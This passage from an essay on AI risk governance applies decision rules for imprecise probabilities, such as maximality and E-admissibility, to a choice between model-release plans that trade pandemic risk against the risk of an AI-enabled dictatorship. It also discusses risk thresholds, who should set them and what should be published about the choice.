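Troffaes gives a similar example with three bets on a coin that has a 28% to 70% chance of landing heads. The first pays 2.35 whatever happens, the second pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and the third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Maximality permits the first bet. But choosing randomly between the second and third, with a 20% chance of the second and an 80% chance of the third, pays an average of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. That is more than the first bet pays, so Troffaes suggests that the first bet may not be optimal.

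A government may be unwilling to toss a coin over which catastrophe to risk, and without the coin toss, no available plan is better than Z for every *k*. Z also has some appeal as a compromise. If half the officials think *k* is 5 and the other half think it is 20, Z is everyone's second choice. E-admissibility still seems the better rule for a single decision-maker, because no value of *k* makes Z the best plan.

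When severity is given as a range, which plan has the best worst case depends on the unit of measurement. Measured in pandemics, X's expected severity is always 0.01, while Y's could be as high as 0.1, so X has the better worst case. Measured in dictatorships, Y's is always 0.001, while X's could be as high as 0.01, so Y has the better worst case. The officials' views about severity are the same in both calculations.

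| Rule | Permits | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of 0.7% and 0.07% | Z | X, Y, V, W |
| Limits of 2% and 0.2% | All five | None |
| Discarding dominated plans | X, Y, V, Z | W |
| Intersection approach with maximality | X, Y, Z | V, W |
| E-admissibility | X, Y | V, W, Z |

### Probability limits for each level of severity

Other industries set limits that become stricter as accidents become more severe. Many use a frequency–fatality diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often, per year, an accident kills at least that many people. A regulator draws a line across the diagram and forbids risks above it. A second, lower line often marks the level below which risks need no further action. Between the lines, operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, they must do so until further safety measures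 would cost far more than they are worth, which again requires weighing money against lives.

The limits that Koessler and colleagues found for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Even the most lenient would be extremely strict for AI catastrophes. Suppose a regulator starts from one in a million for 1,000 deaths and makes the limit ten times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths. The limit for a pandemic that kills ten million people is then one in ten billion per year. If plan X's risk applies to a single year, it is 100 million times that limit.

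The slope of the line reflects a judgement about severity. If the limit falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, one disaster with 1,000 deaths counts as roughly equivalent to ten disasters with 100 deaths each. A regulator who thinks the single large disaster is worse needs a steeper line. If the limit fell a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, the pandemic's limit would be one in 100 trillion.

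The dictatorship is harder to place on the diagram. If only its 10,000 deaths count, its limit on the less steep line is one in ten million, a thousand times higher than the pandemic's. If it is as bad as 1 to 100 pandemics, equivalent to ten million to a billion deaths, its limit is between one in ten billion and one in a trillion. Setting its limit from the diagram therefore requires someone to convert a loss of freedom into deaths, a comparison that separate limits were meant to avoid.

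Koessler and colleagues propose similar limits for AI, which they call risk thresholds. One might limit how much a model is allowed to increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model.

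They also argue for expressing different risks in the same units. This lets a regulator check whether the limit for cyberattacks is much stricter than the one for pandemics, but it works only if the harms fit on a common scale. A regulator who doubts that they do could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as one for deaths and another for political harm. The regulator would then rank outcomes only within each kind, and nobody could say whether the two limits were equally strict.

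Separate limits don't have to imply an exchange rate between harms, just as the legal thresholds for deaths and money don't. A regulator might limit the risk of a pandemic to 0.7% and the risk of a dictatorship to 0.07%. These limits imply that a dictatorship is ten times as severe as a pandemic if the regulator chose them to allow the same expected severity for each harm, but not if it chose the lowest risks that current safeguards can achieve.

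Later work has not settled on figures. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. The OECD article *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as the paper by Koessler and colleagues, warns against copying aviation. The FAA can require that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour, but participants in discussions at the AI Action Summit saw difficulties in setting similar limits for frontier AI. One difference is that engineers can learn from decades of flights and component failures, and there is no comparable record for outcomes such as AI-enabled dictatorships.

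*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to newer proposals that combine quantitative risk tiers with models of specific scenarios. These could make the estimates for X and Y more credible, and better estimates would sometimes settle the choice. For example, if X's risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the switch point could be anywhere from 5 to 20, so narrowing that range would help anyone who thinks *k* is about 8. But even perfect estimates of both probabilities would not determine the value of *k*.

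### Does every choice reveal a ranking?

An economist who equates preference with choice could object that the officials rank the two catastrophes whether they admit it or not. If they pick X, they treat the dictatorship as at least as bad as ten pandemics, and if they pick Y, they treat it as no worse than ten pandemics. On this view, refusing to state a ranking only hides the weights, and it would be more honest to publish them so that others can criticise them.

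A single choice doesn't reveal whether the person making it has judged how severe the outcomes are. Suppose one official picks X because she thinks a dictatorship is as bad as 50 pandemics. She would switch to Y only if Y's risk fell below 0.02%. Another has no view on which plan is better and picks X because a decision is due today. He would switch to Y if it were slightly cheaper.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls the second official's situation "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may have good reasons for either choice and no ranking of the two losses, but he can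 still be sure that either loss would be less bad than the destruction of all Iraq.

Sen says such a gap may be tentative, because Ashraf lacks information or time to think, or assertive, because he has reasoned as far as he can and concluded that neither loss is worse. Deaths and freedom have different units, but that doesn't prove that the pandemic and the dictatorship can't be ranked. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, although no common unit measures both.

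The objection is much stronger when there is a series of choices. Suppose the officials pick X over Y, accepting a 1% risk of the pandemic. Later they accept a 0.1% risk of the dictatorship to avoid a 0.5% risk of the pandemic. E-admissibility permits each choice separately, since the switch point is 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. But together, the choices carry a pandemic risk of about 1% and a dictatorship risk of about 0.1%. The opposite choices would have carried the same risk of dictatorship and half the risk of a pandemic.

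To avoid such results, the officials could judge their decisions together or use the same value of *k* each time. The objector is therefore right that a government needs something like a weight, but the weight can be a working convention. A country that sets its voting age at 18 doesn't claim that people gain good judgement on their eighteenth birthday. Two governments could likewise use different values of *k* without either being wrong about severity.

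The objector is also right that a range can hide a choice of weights. Officials who quietly exclude every *k* above 9 have decided in favour of Y while appearing neutral. This is a reason to publish and defend the range, but it doesn't show that the officials should have used one number.

### Who should choose, and what they should publish

AI companies currently mostly make these choices themselves, often without stating them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. A company that states no limit still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are enough, but outsiders can't easily examine that limit or notice when it weakens. Most of the frameworks were also unclear about who made the final decision or had a veto.

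Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. This seems right especially for the choice between X and Y. A company's engineers may know more than anyone about the probabilities, and they can discard W on their own. But their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how many pandemics would be as bad as a dictatorship. The company also profits from a release, while people who never agreed to the risk would bear most of the harm.

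Leaving the choice to regulators also has problems. They may depend on the company for information, and they can be too slow when a model is nearly ready. A pandemic would also cross borders, so one country's regulator would be setting limits for people it doesn't represent. The first two problems are smaller if the regulator sets the range for *k*, and a rule for choosing within it, before any particular model is under consideration. The company would then apply both.

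Public debate can narrow the range of views without producing full agreement. In Sen's example, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about the ideal society, but both could firmly support abolishing slavery. People with very different views of the dictatorship could likewise agree that it is worse than one pandemic, or that no one should choose W. Sen thinks that rankings people agree on after such debate have special standing, and he accepts that many pairs may remain unranked. Reasoning alone can't then determine which maximal option to take.

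Whoever makes the choice should therefore publish more than the result:

- the plans they considered, including not releasing the model, with a range of probabilities for each kind of harm;
- the range of weights they used, who set it and why;
- which plans they discarded, and whether each was dominated or worse on every weighting;
- what decided between the remaining plans, and whether it was a judgement about severity, a standing convention or something else, such as cost.

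The last item keeps later officials from misreading the decision. If a government picks X because it is cheaper but doesn't say so, they may cite the decision as proof that the dictatorship is worse than ten pandemics. Some details, such as how an attacker might use the model, would have to stay secret, but the weights used in the decision and the reasons for it would rarely help an attacker.

California's SB 53 offers one way to enforce such rules. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. A company that wrote its limits, range and tie-breaking rule into its framework could be fined for ignoring them, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.
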